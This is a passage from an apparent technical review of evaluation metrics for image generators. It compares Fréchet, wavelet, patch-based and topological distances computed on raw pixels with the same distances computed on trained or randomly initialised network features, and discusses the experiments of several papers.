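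However, the score never compares a generated image with a real one. Khrulkov and Oseledets point out that adding the same constant to every image leaves the score unchanged. Any other operation that preserves distances within the set also leaves it unchanged. A generator that matched the real distribution perfectly, except that every image was a photographic negative or had its pixels shuffled in the same way, would still get a perfect score. Khrulkov and Oseledets did not claim that the score agrees with human judgement, and advised using it together with FID for natural images. The later Topology Distance of Horak and colleagues counts connected pieces instead of loops and works on network features.

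The Fréchet distance on raw values compares the two sets directly. *Probabilistic Matching of Real and Generated Data Statistics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Pilar and Wahlström, 2023) used it for GANs that generate scientific data. In fields such as cosmology and particle physics, a GAN can replace a computationally demanding simulation, but its samples must be both individually realistic and in the right proportions. The values in this data are measurements, and a shift by one position may be a real physical difference. The size of the covariance matrix is also less of an obstacle. The largest of the detector readings that Khrulkov and Oseledets used has 288 values, which gives only 41,616 distinct entries.

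If this distance is zero, the average of every quadratic quantity matches, including the average power at each spatial frequency. The spread of that power across samples may still differ, so Pilar and Wahlström reported three further measures, among them a comparison of histograms of the power at individual frequencies and a score on hand-chosen physical features.

### Patches at several scales

In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), Karras, Aila and colleagues avoided the huge covariance matrix by cutting images into small patches. They first split each image into a Laplacian pyramid, which consists of a 16 by 16 miniature and the detail needed to get from each size to the next, up to full resolution. Each level holds one range of spatial frequencies.

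They took 128 random patches of 7 by 7 pixels from each of 16,384 images at each level, about 2.1 million patches per level. With three colours, each patch is a list of 147 numbers, which they rescaled by the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. They then compared real and generated patches with the sliced Wasserstein distance. Computing the Wasserstein distance in 147 dimensions takes a lot of computation, but in one dimension it only requires sorting both lists and pairing them in order. So they projected all patches onto a random direction, sorted them, measured the average gap between pairs and repeated the process for 512 directions.

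The result is one distance per scale. On 128 by 128 celebrity faces, the average over the four scales (multiplied by 1,000) was 9.28 for an earlier GAN and 2.96 for the best GAN from Karras and colleagues. The images were visibly better, but MS-SSIM, an older measure of variety that compares generated images only with each other, barely changed, from 0.2854 to 0.2828. When they made the training batches too small, the images looked unnatural and the average rose to 46.23. The distance was 75.42 at the finest scale and 26.57 at the coarsest, so the damage was greatest in fine detail. Karras and colleagues checked the score against their own impression of the images and ran no study with other viewers.

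The random directions add noise to the distance. Veeramacheneni and colleagues computed it five times for each of two face generators and got $175.3 \pm 3.5$ and $108.6 \pm 6.8$. They call the measure unreliable because of this noise. That seems too harsh here, since the gap between the generators is almost ten times the larger spread.

*MSW* (2026) replaces the random directions with fixed ones. It uses the patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which describe a patch as a sum of waves, at several scales and on colour axes that contrast opposing colours. With random filters instead, the distance failed to detect noise on celebrity faces even at ten times the level that the fixed filters needed. Filters learned from data gave the same detection thresholds as the fixed ones in this test. The colour axes, also chosen by hand, made a large difference, as the noise threshold was ten times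 higher with plain red, green and blue.

### Splitting the Fréchet distance by frequency

The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD) of Veeramacheneni and colleagues, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is the most developed alternative to FID that uses no network. It starts from the Haar wavelet transform. For each block of four neighbouring pixels $p, q, r, s$, the transform computes

$$\frac{p+q+r+s}{2}, \quad \frac{p-q+r-s}{2}, \quad \frac{p+q-r-s}{2}, \quad \frac{p-q-r+s}{2} .$$

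The first number is twice the block's average, and the other three hold the differences across, down and along the diagonal. Together they determine the four pixels exactly. Doing this for every block produces four half-size images. The wavelet packet transform repeats the process on each of these images, and after four rounds there are $4^4 = 256$ small images, called packets. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, each packet has 16 by 16 positions and three colours, or 768 numbers, and covers one band of frequencies. FWD is the average of the Fréchet distances for the 256 packets.

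The transform alone changes nothing. It is orthonormal, which means that it rotates or reflects pixel space without stretching it. If $U$ is the matrix of the transform, the mean becomes $U\mu$ and the covariance $U\Sigma U^{\mathsf T}$. Then

$$\lVert U\mu_r - U\mu_g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2, \qquad (U\Sigma_r U^{\mathsf T}\, U\Sigma_g U^{\mathsf T})^{1/2} = U(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}U^{\mathsf T},$$

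and the trace is unaffected by $U$. A single Fréchet distance over all the wavelet numbers therefore equals the Fréchet distance on pixels. Lee and Kim reach the same conclusion from another side, by showing that the contributions of separate directions add up to the full distance in any orthonormal basis.

So any advantage of FWD has to come from computing the distance band by band and averaging. This step removes information. Matching two full distributions also matches each of their bands, at a cost that is the sum of the costs per band. Matching every band on its own can only be cheaper, so

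$$\mathrm{FWD} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\mathrm{FD}_p \;\le\; \frac{1}{256}\,\mathrm{FD}_{\text{pixels}} .$$

The band distances don't measure how the bands vary together. Suppose there are two bands with one number each, and each number has mean 0 and variance 1 in both the real and generated images. The two numbers are always equal in the real images, and one is always the negative of the other in the generated images. Both band distances are 0, while the full Fréchet distance is 4. If the bands are uncorrelated in both sets, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and FWD is the pixel distance divided by 256.

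Each packet's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, few enough to estimate from 50,000 images. Computing a separate distance for each packet also shows which frequencies a generator gets wrong.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues divide all pixel values by 255, which shrinks every band's distance by the same factor, and then take a plain mean. Coarse differences in brightness and colour therefore keep all the weight they have in pixel space. Scaling each band to the same variance first would have changed the balance between frequencies. If a generator were perfect except that every pixel was too bright by $\delta$, its pixel distance would be $196{,}608\,\delta^2$ and its FWD $768\,\delta^2$. For an error of 6 levels out of 255, which is hard to see, the FWD would be 0.43, slightly more than the 0.408 reported for DDGAN, a cross between a diffusion model and a GAN, on celebrity faces.

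In *WaiT for the Signal*, Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance when they adopted the measure at Meta. They drop the packet that holds the coarsest averages, because it would otherwise dominate the score, and average over the remaining 255. They call this version hFWD and use it only for texture.

### Faces, wheat fields and satellite images

The main experiment on FWD uses a generator, Projected FastGAN, that probably had an unfair advantage under FID. It is a GAN whose discriminator, the network that tells real from generated images, contains a network trained on ImageNet, so training pushes the generator's output towards ImageNet-like features. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with DDGAN on three kinds of images and with StyleGAN2, another GAN, on a fourth. Lower FWD and FID scores are better.

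| Images | Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ) | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 685.9 | 1.388 |
| | DDGAN | 7.64 | 199.8 | 0.408 |
| Faces from Flickr (FFHQ) | Projected FastGAN | 4.11 | 593.1 | 0.651 |
| | StyleGAN2 | 4.28 | 420.3 | 0.312 |
| Wheat and rye fields | Projected FastGAN | 4.68 | 171.6 | 1.442 |
| | DDGAN | 26.23 | 232.9 | 1.357 |
| Satellite images | Projected FastGAN | 8.96 | 424.9 | 0.755 |
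| | DDGAN | 23.62 | 404.7 | 0.115 |

Projected FastGAN has a better FID than DDGAN on all four datasets and a worse FWD on all four. FD-DINOv2 ranks the two models the same way as FWD except on the fields. On the celebrity faces, FID is misleading, because Projected FastGAN's pictures contain more deformed faces and some floating heads. Its better FID there seems to come from matching the frequencies of Inception's labels more closely than DDGAN does. When Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception on 40 facial attributes, FID also favoured DDGAN, by 3.1 to 5.6.

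The result on the fields is much weaker. The two FWD values differ by 6%. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, random draws of 50,000 images changed FWD by about 5%, so the difference may be little more than sampling noise. Inception retrained on the field images still gave Projected FastGAN the better score, but it was retrained on only 3,600 photographs.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues showed 50 volunteers pairs of one real and one generated picture and asked which was real. On the celebrity faces, the volunteers chose the generated picture 32.5% of the time for DDGAN and 20% for Projected FastGAN, which supports FWD's ranking. On the fields, the figures were 57% and 50%. If the thousand or so responses were spread evenly over the four conditions, the standard error of that 7-point difference is about 4.5 points, too large to settle which generator is better.

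A second comparison used four versions of Stable Diffusion and ratings from a public leaderboard.

| Version | FID | FD-DINOv2 | FWD | User rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.9 | 124.9 | 17.5 | 14 |
| 2.1 | 15.4 | 132.0 | 21.2 | 22 |
| 3.0 (Medium) | 18.7 | 158.6 | 6.6 | 45 |
| 3.5 (Large) | 17.9 | 157.8 | 5.0 | 61 |

FWD puts five of the six pairs of models in the same order as the users, while FID and FD-DINOv2 each do so for only one. This is the best result for FWD, but it comes from four models in one family, and the users rated different images from the ones Veeramacheneni and colleagues scored.

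More human data comes from PIPAL, a collection of damaged photographs with 1.13 million human judgements. For each of its 116 kinds of damage, Pavasovic and colleagues computed the distance between the damaged and undamaged photographs. The rank correlation with human preference was 0.663 for hFWD and 0.656 for FID computed on full-resolution crops. The fixed transform in hFWD was thus about as good as Inception at ranking damage to fine detail. PIPAL contains altered photographs, though, so the comparison does not show how either measure would rank whole generators.

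Veeramacheneni and colleagues also tried to manipulate the scores. Following an earlier attack on FID, they selected 50,000 of 250,000 StyleGAN2 faces to minimise FID. FID fell by 53%, from 4.28 to 2.03, and FD-DINOv2 fell by 1.5%, while FWD rose by 18%, from 0.338 to 0.398. They describe FWD as unaffected in one place and as penalising the manipulation in another, and the second description fits these results better.

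Their corruption tests applied blur, noise and JPEG compression at increasing strength. FID fell over the last quarter of the noise range even though the images kept getting noisier, while FWD and FD-DINOv2 rose more steadily. *TRIG* (2026) found a similar fault when it blurred ImageNet photographs and the output of 12 generators. FID and KID barely changed under mild blur, and under heavy blur they gave the real photographs worse scores than the generated images.

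### Texture without objects

Critics reply that these scores respond to frequency content but not to objects. For the Fréchet distance on pixels and for FWD, this follows from the formula. Images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as a collection of photographs are cloudy patterns with the right amount of coarse and fine variation but no people, trees or houses. Their Fréchet distance from the photographs is 0, and so is their FWD, since a linear transform of the pixels cannot create a difference in means or covariances. FWD also still fails on fine stripes, where it gives flat grey half the distance of a correctly striped image.

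The patch-based distances compare whole distributions along each direction, so the cloudy patterns would not get good scores so easily. But a 7 by 7 pixel patch shows little more than an edge at full resolution and covers less than half the width of the image at the coarsest scale. The score does not record where in the image the patch came from. *MSW* reports that distances on network features can separate pairs of object categories in COCO with several times fewer images than its own distance needs. Its filters also ignore any constant shift in colour, however large, which a distance on CLIP features detects.

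In the results of Pavasovic and colleagues for ImageNet pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, the recent diffusion model RAE has an FID of 1.13, and ADM, a diffusion model from 2021, has 7.72. Their hFWD scores are almost the same, 1.56 and 1.53. RAE's hFWD score reflects a real flaw, because enlarged crops of its pictures show checkerboard artefacts that its excellent FID does not reveal. But hFWD alone would rank ADM level with RAE, one of the best models of 2026, so Pavasovic and colleagues report it alongside FID and the version of FID computed on crops.

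## Experiments that compute the same score on pixels and on features

FWD and FID use different representations and also compute the distance differently, so a disagreement between them cannot be attributed to the representation alone. A cleaner experiment applies the same formula to the same images, once on pixels and once on features. Few papers have done this, and the main ones, from 2018 to 2020, used GANs that are now obsolete. The newest evidence comes from 2026 methods that train a generator with a distance between sets.

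### Staged damage to faces and bedrooms

Xu and colleagues (2018) ran the fullest comparison. They used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 centred photographs of celebrities, and bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scenes. Their feature extractor was ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which gives 512 numbers per image. VGG and Inception gave very similar results. Three of their scores (MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the Wasserstein distance and the 1-NN test) need only the distances between pairs of images, so they can be computed the same way on pixels and on features.

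Nobody knows the correct score for a real GAN, so Xu and colleagues altered one of two image sets step by step and checked whether each score changed as they predicted. Each set held 2,000 images, and they ran every test five times with new random seeds.

They first replaced a growing share of a set of real images with images from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. The distance from the reference set should grow with that share. On features, all three scores rose. On pixels, MMD rose, the Wasserstein distance barely changed, and the 1-NN accuracy on real images fell. Results were similar when they used random noise or CIFAR-10 photographs instead of the GAN's images.

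The falling accuracy means that more than half of the real images had their nearest neighbour in the altered set. Xu and colleagues conclude that DCGAN represents the main types of real image quite well in pixel space. Slightly over-smooth output seems at least as likely an explanation, because an image close to the average of a group is nearer to the group's members than they are to each other, and so can be the nearest neighbour of many real images that it doesn't resemble. In a separate run on features, the same 1-NN test indicates that DCGAN covers the real images poorly, with an accuracy of 75.9% on real images and 89.2% on generated ones, against about 50% for two sets of real photographs.

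Mode collapse merges several kinds of image into one. To simulate it, Xu and colleagues took two separate sets of real images and grouped the training images into 50 clusters. In the second set, they replaced the images of one cluster after another with the cluster's centre. On features, every score rose. On pixels, MMD and the overall 1-NN accuracy rose, but the accuracy on real images and the Wasserstein distance fell again. The Wasserstein distance to the reference set was smaller for the collapsed set than for a second set of real images.

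This result is expected if the centre is an average of pixels, because blurred averages have an advantage in pixel space, but the paper does not specify whether it is. If the best partner for a real image is no closer than a typical member of its cluster, replacing that partner with the centre halves the squared distance and so cuts the distance by about 29%. A GAN that repeated one sharp face per cluster would not get this reduction.

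Pixels did better on mode dropping, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of image altogether. Xu and colleagues removed clusters at random from the second set and replaced them with images from the remaining clusters. All three scores rose, on pixels as well as on features. The Inception Score and the Mode Score failed this test, although the scores on raw pixels passed it. The Mode Score is a variant of the Inception Score that also takes account of how often each category occurs among the real images. Both use a trained network's category probabilities, and both barely moved even after almost all clusters were gone. On bedrooms, they also improved as the share of generated images grew. Xu and colleagues suspect that categories learned from ImageNet do not suit faces and bedrooms.

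The last test applied small shifts and rotations to the images, which should not change a good score. All three scores stayed almost constant when computed on features, but when computed on pixels they changed as if the altered images came from a different distribution.

| Change to the second set | Correct response | MMD on pixels | Wasserstein on pixels | 1-NN accuracy on pixels | All three on features |
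|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN images mixed in | Rise | Rises | Almost flat | Falls on real images | Rise |
| Clusters replaced by their centres | Rise | Rises | Falls | Rises overall, falls on real images | Rise |
| Clusters removed | Rise | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rise |
| Images shifted or rotated | No change | Rises | Rises | Rises | Almost flat |

MMD on pixels therefore failed only on the shifts and rotations, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. CelebA's faces are centred, so a set with many off-centre or tilted faces does have a different distribution. Xu and colleagues assume that a generator should not score worse for this, which is reasonable for portraits but wrong for scientific data such as detector readings. They also point out that convolutional networks are known to tolerate such changes. MMD still worked on features from a network with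 random weights, so training may not be the only reason features do better.

The Wasserstein result may partly reflect the number of images. Xu and colleagues suggest that 2,000 were too few for this distance. With more, it might have responded to the GAN's images on pixels too, but they did not test this. Even so, the features needed fewer images to give a usable result, which helps when monitoring a generator during training.

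Deliberately damaged images have more regular flaws than the images real generators make. In *Comparing Quantitative Metrics for Generative Adversarial Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Slangewal (2019) applied the same code to nine GANs while they trained on CIFAR-10, eight of them for 100 passes through the training images. On features, MMD and the Wasserstein distance followed each other extremely closely. The three scores on pixels resembled each other less closely. Pixel and feature scores differed most for ACGAN, a GAN that is given the category of image to make. On pixels, ACGAN scored fairly well on MMD and the Wasserstein distance early in training and much worse later, while on features it scored very well.

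For three other GANs, all the scores showed steady improvement. Slangewal did not ask anyone to look at the images, so the thesis does not show whether pixels or features gave the correct result for ACGAN. Agreement between two feature-based scores is also weak evidence that they are correct, because both use the same activations and would share any error in them.

### Topology Distance

Horak and colleagues compared pixels with features in 2020 using a score of their own, the Topology Distance. For a set of $n$ images, they link any two that are closer than a threshold and raise the threshold from zero. At first every image is a separate piece. As links appear, the pieces merge until one is left, and each merge happens at some value of the threshold. The $n - 1$ merge values, sorted by size, form a list $l$ that describes the shape of the set. The score is the Euclidean distance between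 the two lists:

$$\mathrm{TD} = \lVert l(F_r) - l(F_g) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $F_r$ and $F_g$ are the feature vectors of the real and generated images.

In the earlier one-feature example, the real values 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 give six merges at 0 and one at 4. Generator A (4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6) gives six at 0 and one at 2, so its Topology Distance is 2. Generator B (0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8) gives five at 0 and two at 4. Its list differs from the real one by 4 in the sixth entry only, so its distance is 4. The score therefore detects B's error, which the Fréchet distance and the cubic kernel both missed. But like the Geometry Score, the Topology Distance never compares a generated image with a real one, so a generator that produced every real value plus 100 would get a perfect score of 0.

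To compare the two spaces, Horak and colleagues trained two copies of WGAN-GP, a GAN whose discriminator estimates a Wasserstein distance. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), and the other on CIFAR-10 for 200. At several points during training, they computed the Topology Distance between generated and real images, on pixels and on features, and averaged it over ten groups of 500 real images and the generated ones. They judged that the feature version separated the stages of training better and was more consistent, and they attributed this to learned features generalising better.

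The Fashion-MNIST half of the experiment cannot support that explanation, because the feature extractor was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to classify Fashion-MNIST images. Its features did not have to transfer to another dataset. At most, the result shows that features tuned to a dataset work well on that dataset.

The CIFAR-10 half is a better test because the extractor was Inception, trained on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet includes many of both. Horak and colleagues also used the length of training as their measure of quality, and a GAN does not always improve as it trains. In Slangewal's thesis, for example, the scores rose and fell steeply over 100 epochs. The network's structure is an obvious alternative explanation, which Horak and colleagues did not test. Lower dimensionality is a less obvious one, since a CIFAR-10 image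 has 3,072 values and Inception's pooled vector has 2,048.

A further experiment, presented as evidence for features, uses CIFAR-100-C, a collection of small photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, including noise, frost and elastic warping, at five levels of severity. A good score should rise with severity, and the Topology Distance did so more consistently than the Geometry Score for many of the corruptions. However, the Geometry Score counts loops and works on pixels, so the two scores differ in both the statistic and the space, and the improvement could come from either. Computing the Topology Distance on the pixels of the same images would have separated the two effects.

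Their most informative test in this respect held the features fixed and varied the statistic. They damaged CelebA faces in three ways:

- They added random noise to every pixel.
- They covered 7 of 64 regions of the face with a single colour.
- They swapped two of 16 regions, and did this twice.

Horak and colleagues consider the faces worse in that order, which agrees with an earlier paper's visual assessment. FID and KID improved with each successive kind of damage, while the Topology Distance got worse, as it should. All three scores used the same Inception features.

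FID has a large upward bias with only 500 images per group, but that cannot fully explain its wrong order, because KID's estimate has no such bias and gave the same order. The features must have contained enough information to order the damage correctly, since the Topology Distance did so from the same vectors. A failure of FID therefore does not by itself show that Inception's features are at fault.

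### A memorisation test on handwritten digits

Comparing pixels and comparing features can also lead to different conclusions about whether a generator has copied its training set. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) tested this on a generator trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The test compares the distances from generated digits to training digits with the distances from generated digits to test digits. If the generator has not memorised anything, the two sets of distances should have about the same distribution. The paper measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1.

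On pixels, the statistic was 0.085 for the memorisation test and 0.027 and 0.033 for the paper's two fidelity checks, so memorisation was the largest departure from a perfect match. On Inception features, the memorisation test gave a value close to the one for two sets of real digits, so it no longer indicated memorisation.

*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* attributes the gap on pixels to handwriting. The training and test digits come from different writers, and pixel distance responds strongly to stroke and slant, which Inception features largely ignore. This explanation may well be right, but a generator that had copied the strokes of particular training digits would also produce a gap on pixels and none on Inception features. Real digits by the same writers as the training set, withheld from the generator, would help to decide between the explanations. If they show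 the same gap, the writers are the cause. A feature space that ignores handwriting avoids a gap caused by different writers, but it would also miss copied handwriting.

### Training a generator with and without a feature extractor

A distance between sets can serve as a training signal as well as a score. This puts heavier demands on the space, because the distance must tell every generated image in which direction to move. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, proposed a method of this kind. The generator turns noise into an image in one step. During training, every generated image $x$ receives a displacement

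$$V(x) = \frac{\sum_j k(x, r_j)\,(r_j - x)}{\sum_j k(x, r_j)} - \frac{\sum_i k(x, g_i)\,(g_i - x)}{\sum_i k(x, g_i)}, \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert / \tau},$$

where $r_j$ are real images, $g_i$ are other generated images, and $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Each image moves towards nearby real images and away from nearby generated ones, and the generator learns to produce the displaced version. When the two sets match, the pulls cancel. Without the denominators, and with a suitable kernel, the displacement is the one that minimises MMD, so the method is closely related to a score that evaluators already use.

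All of this depends on which images count as near. Suppose that every image in a batch is about equally far from $x$. The weights are then equal, the terms in $x$ cancel, and the formula reduces to

$$V(x) = \bar r - \bar g ,$$

the difference between the average real and the average generated image. Every generated image gets the same push, and training can match nothing beyond the average. Distances between images in a high-dimensional space with much irrelevant variation do tend to be similar, so this is a real danger for pixels.

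Deng and colleagues could not make their method work on ImageNet without a feature extractor. In a controlled series of runs, a generator trained with MMD and no feature extractor reached an FID of 214.6. When they computed the displacement on a pretrained network's activations at several scales and positions, the FID fell to 18.61. Changes to the scaling, the weights and the use of category labels lowered it to 8.46.

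However, the failed run used codes from an autoencoder, not raw pixels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Here, each image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 4,096 numbers. These codes are also learned, but for reconstruction, and the distance between two codes need not reflect how similar the images look. The large improvement therefore came from replacing one learned representation with another. It also coincided with a change from one comparison per image to many, because the feature version compares each scale and position separately.

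The phrase "pixel-space generation" can mislead here, because Deng and colleagues also trained generators that output raw pixels but still used a feature extractor to compute the displacement. The choice of extractor mattered even more for these generators. The FID was 32.11 with a small network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, 9.35 with a larger version trained for longer and then briefly on category labels, and 3.70 after adding a second pretrained network.

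They attribute the need for features to noise in the displacement, which comes from using a limited batch of images and has a variance that grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Their robotics experiments fit this explanation. The generator there produces movement commands, which have far fewer dimensions than images, and the method worked on the raw values. It hung a tool correctly in 38% of trials and pushed a T-shaped block into place in 86%, compared with 30% and 91% for a diffusion-based controller that needs 100 steps. They did not try a feature extractor on these tasks, so the results show only that raw values can be good enough.

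The image experiments were scored with FID, which is not neutral because it uses an ImageNet classifier and the best extractor was also trained on ImageNet labels. Deng and colleagues found that their large model's FID was 1.54 with this label training and 1.72 without it. On FD-DINOv2, the model scored 96.5 at one sampling setting, better than the 122.3 of the best earlier one-step method they list. It scored 143.4 at the setting with the best FID, so the two feature spaces favour different settings. These effects are far too small to account for the fall from 214.6 to 18.61.

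*A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) states that drifting on natural images relies on the feature space of a frozen, pretrained network. Its CIFAR-10 experiments enlarge the images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels in order to use one such network.

*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) made the direct comparison by training generators on CIFAR-10 with the displacement computed either on raw pixels or through a network. The FID was 124.94 on pixels and 12.81 with a network trained from scratch alongside the generator. SNGAN, an older GAN, scored 28.59.

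They ruled out a badly chosen $\tau$ as the cause of the failure. On pixels, four values between 0.002 and 2 kept the FID between 134 and 376 throughout 10,000 training steps, while the learned network reached 27.41 in the same number of steps. The 27.41 was measured without the limit on displacement size that they use in their full method. Adding the limit improved it to 21.57, but improved the FID on pixels only from 150.49 to 126.33.

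Zhang, Hou and colleagues also measured how well each space separates real images from generated ones. They used a Gaussian kernel to estimate the density of each set around an image, then assigned the image to the denser set. On pixels, the accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training, so the test failed to detect that the generated images were poor. In a 1-NN test, accuracy near 50% would normally mean that the two sets match. Using features from a frozen MoCo-v2 network, trained on ImageNet without labels, raised the accuracy and improved the FID. Adapting the network's last stage to the task improved both further.

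Only this frozen network provides evidence about transfer, because it was trained on ImageNet and then used to compare CIFAR-10 images. The network trained from scratch learns to tell the current real and generated images apart, much as a GAN's discriminator does, and it changes as the generator changes. It would make a poor scorer because each generator would have its own feature space, so the scores would not be comparable.

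A toy example in the same paper shows why distances on raw data can be so uninformative. Each data point has two meaningful dimensions, which place it in one of eight clusters on a ring, and 30 dimensions of pure noise. Clusters on opposite sides of the ring are 4 apart, which adds 16 to the squared distance between their members, while neighbouring clusters add only about 2.3. The noise adds 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so whether two points belong to the same cluster has little effect on the distance between them. After Zhang, Hou and colleagues trained a small network on this data, the displacements agreed much better with those computed from the two meaningful dimensions alone.

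That network has 32 outputs, as many as the raw data has dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot be the whole problem, although the variance explanation might suggest that it is. The share of the distance that comes from variation irrelevant to the task matters more. Photographs are not built from clean signal and independent noise, but small shifts and changes of lighting affect pixel distance much as noise does. Zhang, Hou and colleagues do not claim that features always work better. They note that an encoder that discards relevant differences also removes useful guidance for the generator.

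Comparing generated and real images in a learned feature space can fail too. *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes attempts to train drifting generators from scratch in the feature space of a representation autoencoder, which uses a pretrained network's features as its codes. The generator outputs these features, and a separate decoder turns them into a picture. Without an additional feature extractor, training failed, as it did on the codes of an ordinary autoencoder. It worked, with an FID of 7.04, when the decoder turned each generated code into a picture and the pretrained network extracted features from that picture for the comparison.

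The paper suggests that a poor starting point caused the failure. A generator that outputs features directly can produce features that no image would have, and distances between these and real features may mean little. Decoding the output to an image and re-encoding it ensures that the comparison uses only features of actual images. An evaluator who feeds images to a network always meets this condition.

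## Whether the advantage comes from training or from network structure

A pretrained network differs from raw pixels in three ways. Its structure combines values from neighbouring pixels, it outputs far fewer numbers, and its weights come from training. Only a gain from training is evidence that learned features generalise. To isolate that gain, researchers compute the same score using an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

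### What an untrained network already does

A convolution slides a small filter across an image and records the filter's response at every position. Whatever the filter's weights are, the responses shift when the image shifts, and their average over all positions stays the same except for small effects at the edges.

An untrained filter can correctly order the one-pixel stripe images that pixel distance ordered wrongly. One example is a filter two pixels wide with the arbitrary weights 0.8 and −0.6, whose negative responses are set to zero, as in most networks. On the stripes, its responses alternate between 0.8 and 0, so their average is 0.4. The shifted copy also gives 0.4. Flat grey gives $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.1$ everywhere. Comparing these averages puts the shifted copy at distance 0 from the original and the grey image at distance 0.3.

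A filter with the weights 0.8 and 0.6 would not distinguish the stripes from the grey image, because its output would average 0.7 on both. This happens whenever both weights have the same sign, which is half the time if the signs are random. Ten random filters would all fail only about once in 1,000 draws. But the weights of a random filter rarely add up to zero, so its output also rises or falls with the overall brightness of the image. With the weights 0.8 and 0.6, brightening every pixel by $\delta$ adds $1.4\delta$ to the output.

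Classification experiments confirm that random filters keep useful information. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 3.4% on about 150,000 raw pixel values and 10.3% on 4,096 features from untrained networks. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), a linear classifier on random, pooled features had the correct CIFAR-10 category among its top two predictions nearly 90% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

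This advantage can disappear in deeper networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) kept the first few layers of an ImageNet network random and trained the rest. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more, though according to the paper, other layer sizes or starting weights might do much better. A classifier can also learn which random features to use, whereas a distance between sets uses all of them as given.

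### Random weights with the same score

Xu and colleagues repeated their tests on a ResNet-34 with random weights. The random network has the same structure and 512 outputs as their trained one, so any difference in results comes from training. MMD still worked. The Wasserstein distance became unstable, and the 1-NN accuracy rose much less as the sets diverged. The Inception and Mode Scores became meaningless, as expected, because they rely on category probabilities and the random network has learned no categories.

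MMD's success is weaker evidence for random networks than it looks. The appendix repeats the tests of whether a score can tell the sets apart, which MMD also passed on raw pixels. MMD failed on pixels only when Xu and colleagues shifted and rotated the images, which is where pooling should help most. The results for the other two scores are more informative, and both favour training.

Xu and colleagues also used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to score a GAN trained on the same images. This network separated real from generated images well, especially with the Wasserstein distance, and the scores varied less between runs. However, it outputs 64 numbers per image, while the ImageNet network outputs 512, and they warn that the smaller output alone may explain the improvement. Reducing the ImageNet features to 64 numbers would have tested this.

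An extractor trained on the evaluated dataset also needs category labels, which many image collections lack, and its scores can't be compared with ordinary FIDs. For example, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a residual network instead of Inception for CIFAR-10 in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, and their three GANs scored between 0.088 and 0.112.

### Random features for digits and speech

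Random networks are most attractive for images unlike those in ImageNet, because they are not biased toward photographs. In 2020, Naeem and colleagues tested them on GAN-generated handwritten digits and GAN-generated spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits. They compared 4,096 features from a VGG network trained on ImageNet with 64 features from an untrained VGG.

The study used two scores, coverage and density, based on neighbourhoods around real images. Each neighbourhood reaches as far as the image's fifth-nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Density is the average number of real neighbourhoods that contain a generated image, divided by five, so its expected value is 1 when the real and generated distributions match perfectly.

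| Images | Score | Trained VGG, 4,096 features | Random VGG, 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Density | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| Spoken digits | Coverage | 0.020 | 0.653 |
| Spoken digits | Recall, an older measure of variety | 0.029 | 0.572 |

A higher coverage score is not necessarily more accurate, because an extractor that discards differences between the sets also raises coverage. Naeem and colleagues consider the random features more sensible because the generated digits look good and the generated speech includes all ten digits, but they also say that the speech lacks fidelity. They proved that coverage averages about 0.97 for two matching sets of 10,000 images in any feature space, so the low values on the trained features reflect a real difference between the sets, which may or may not matter to a listener.

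Coverage computed on the random features can still reveal a loss of variety. It fell steadily when Naeem and colleagues gradually increased the share of 0s in a set of real handwritten digits. It also fell, from 0.411 to 0.291, when they restricted the variety of another generator's output, while density barely changed.

The networks compared in the table differ in both training and number of features. Naeem and colleagues also ran a random VGG with all 4,096 features, but they base their argument on the trained network and the small random one.

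### Four untrained networks on photographs

Lee, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, ran the most thorough test of random features. They computed the Fréchet distance with untrained versions of Inception, VGG and two vision transformers, Swin and ViT. For comparison, they also used trained Inception and SwAV, a network trained on images without labels.

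They damaged 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance from the originals. The table compares the distance after their weakest colour change, a 10% jitter in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with the distance after replacing three quarters of the photographs with images from other datasets. The scales differ between networks, so only the ratio of the two distances is comparable across rows.

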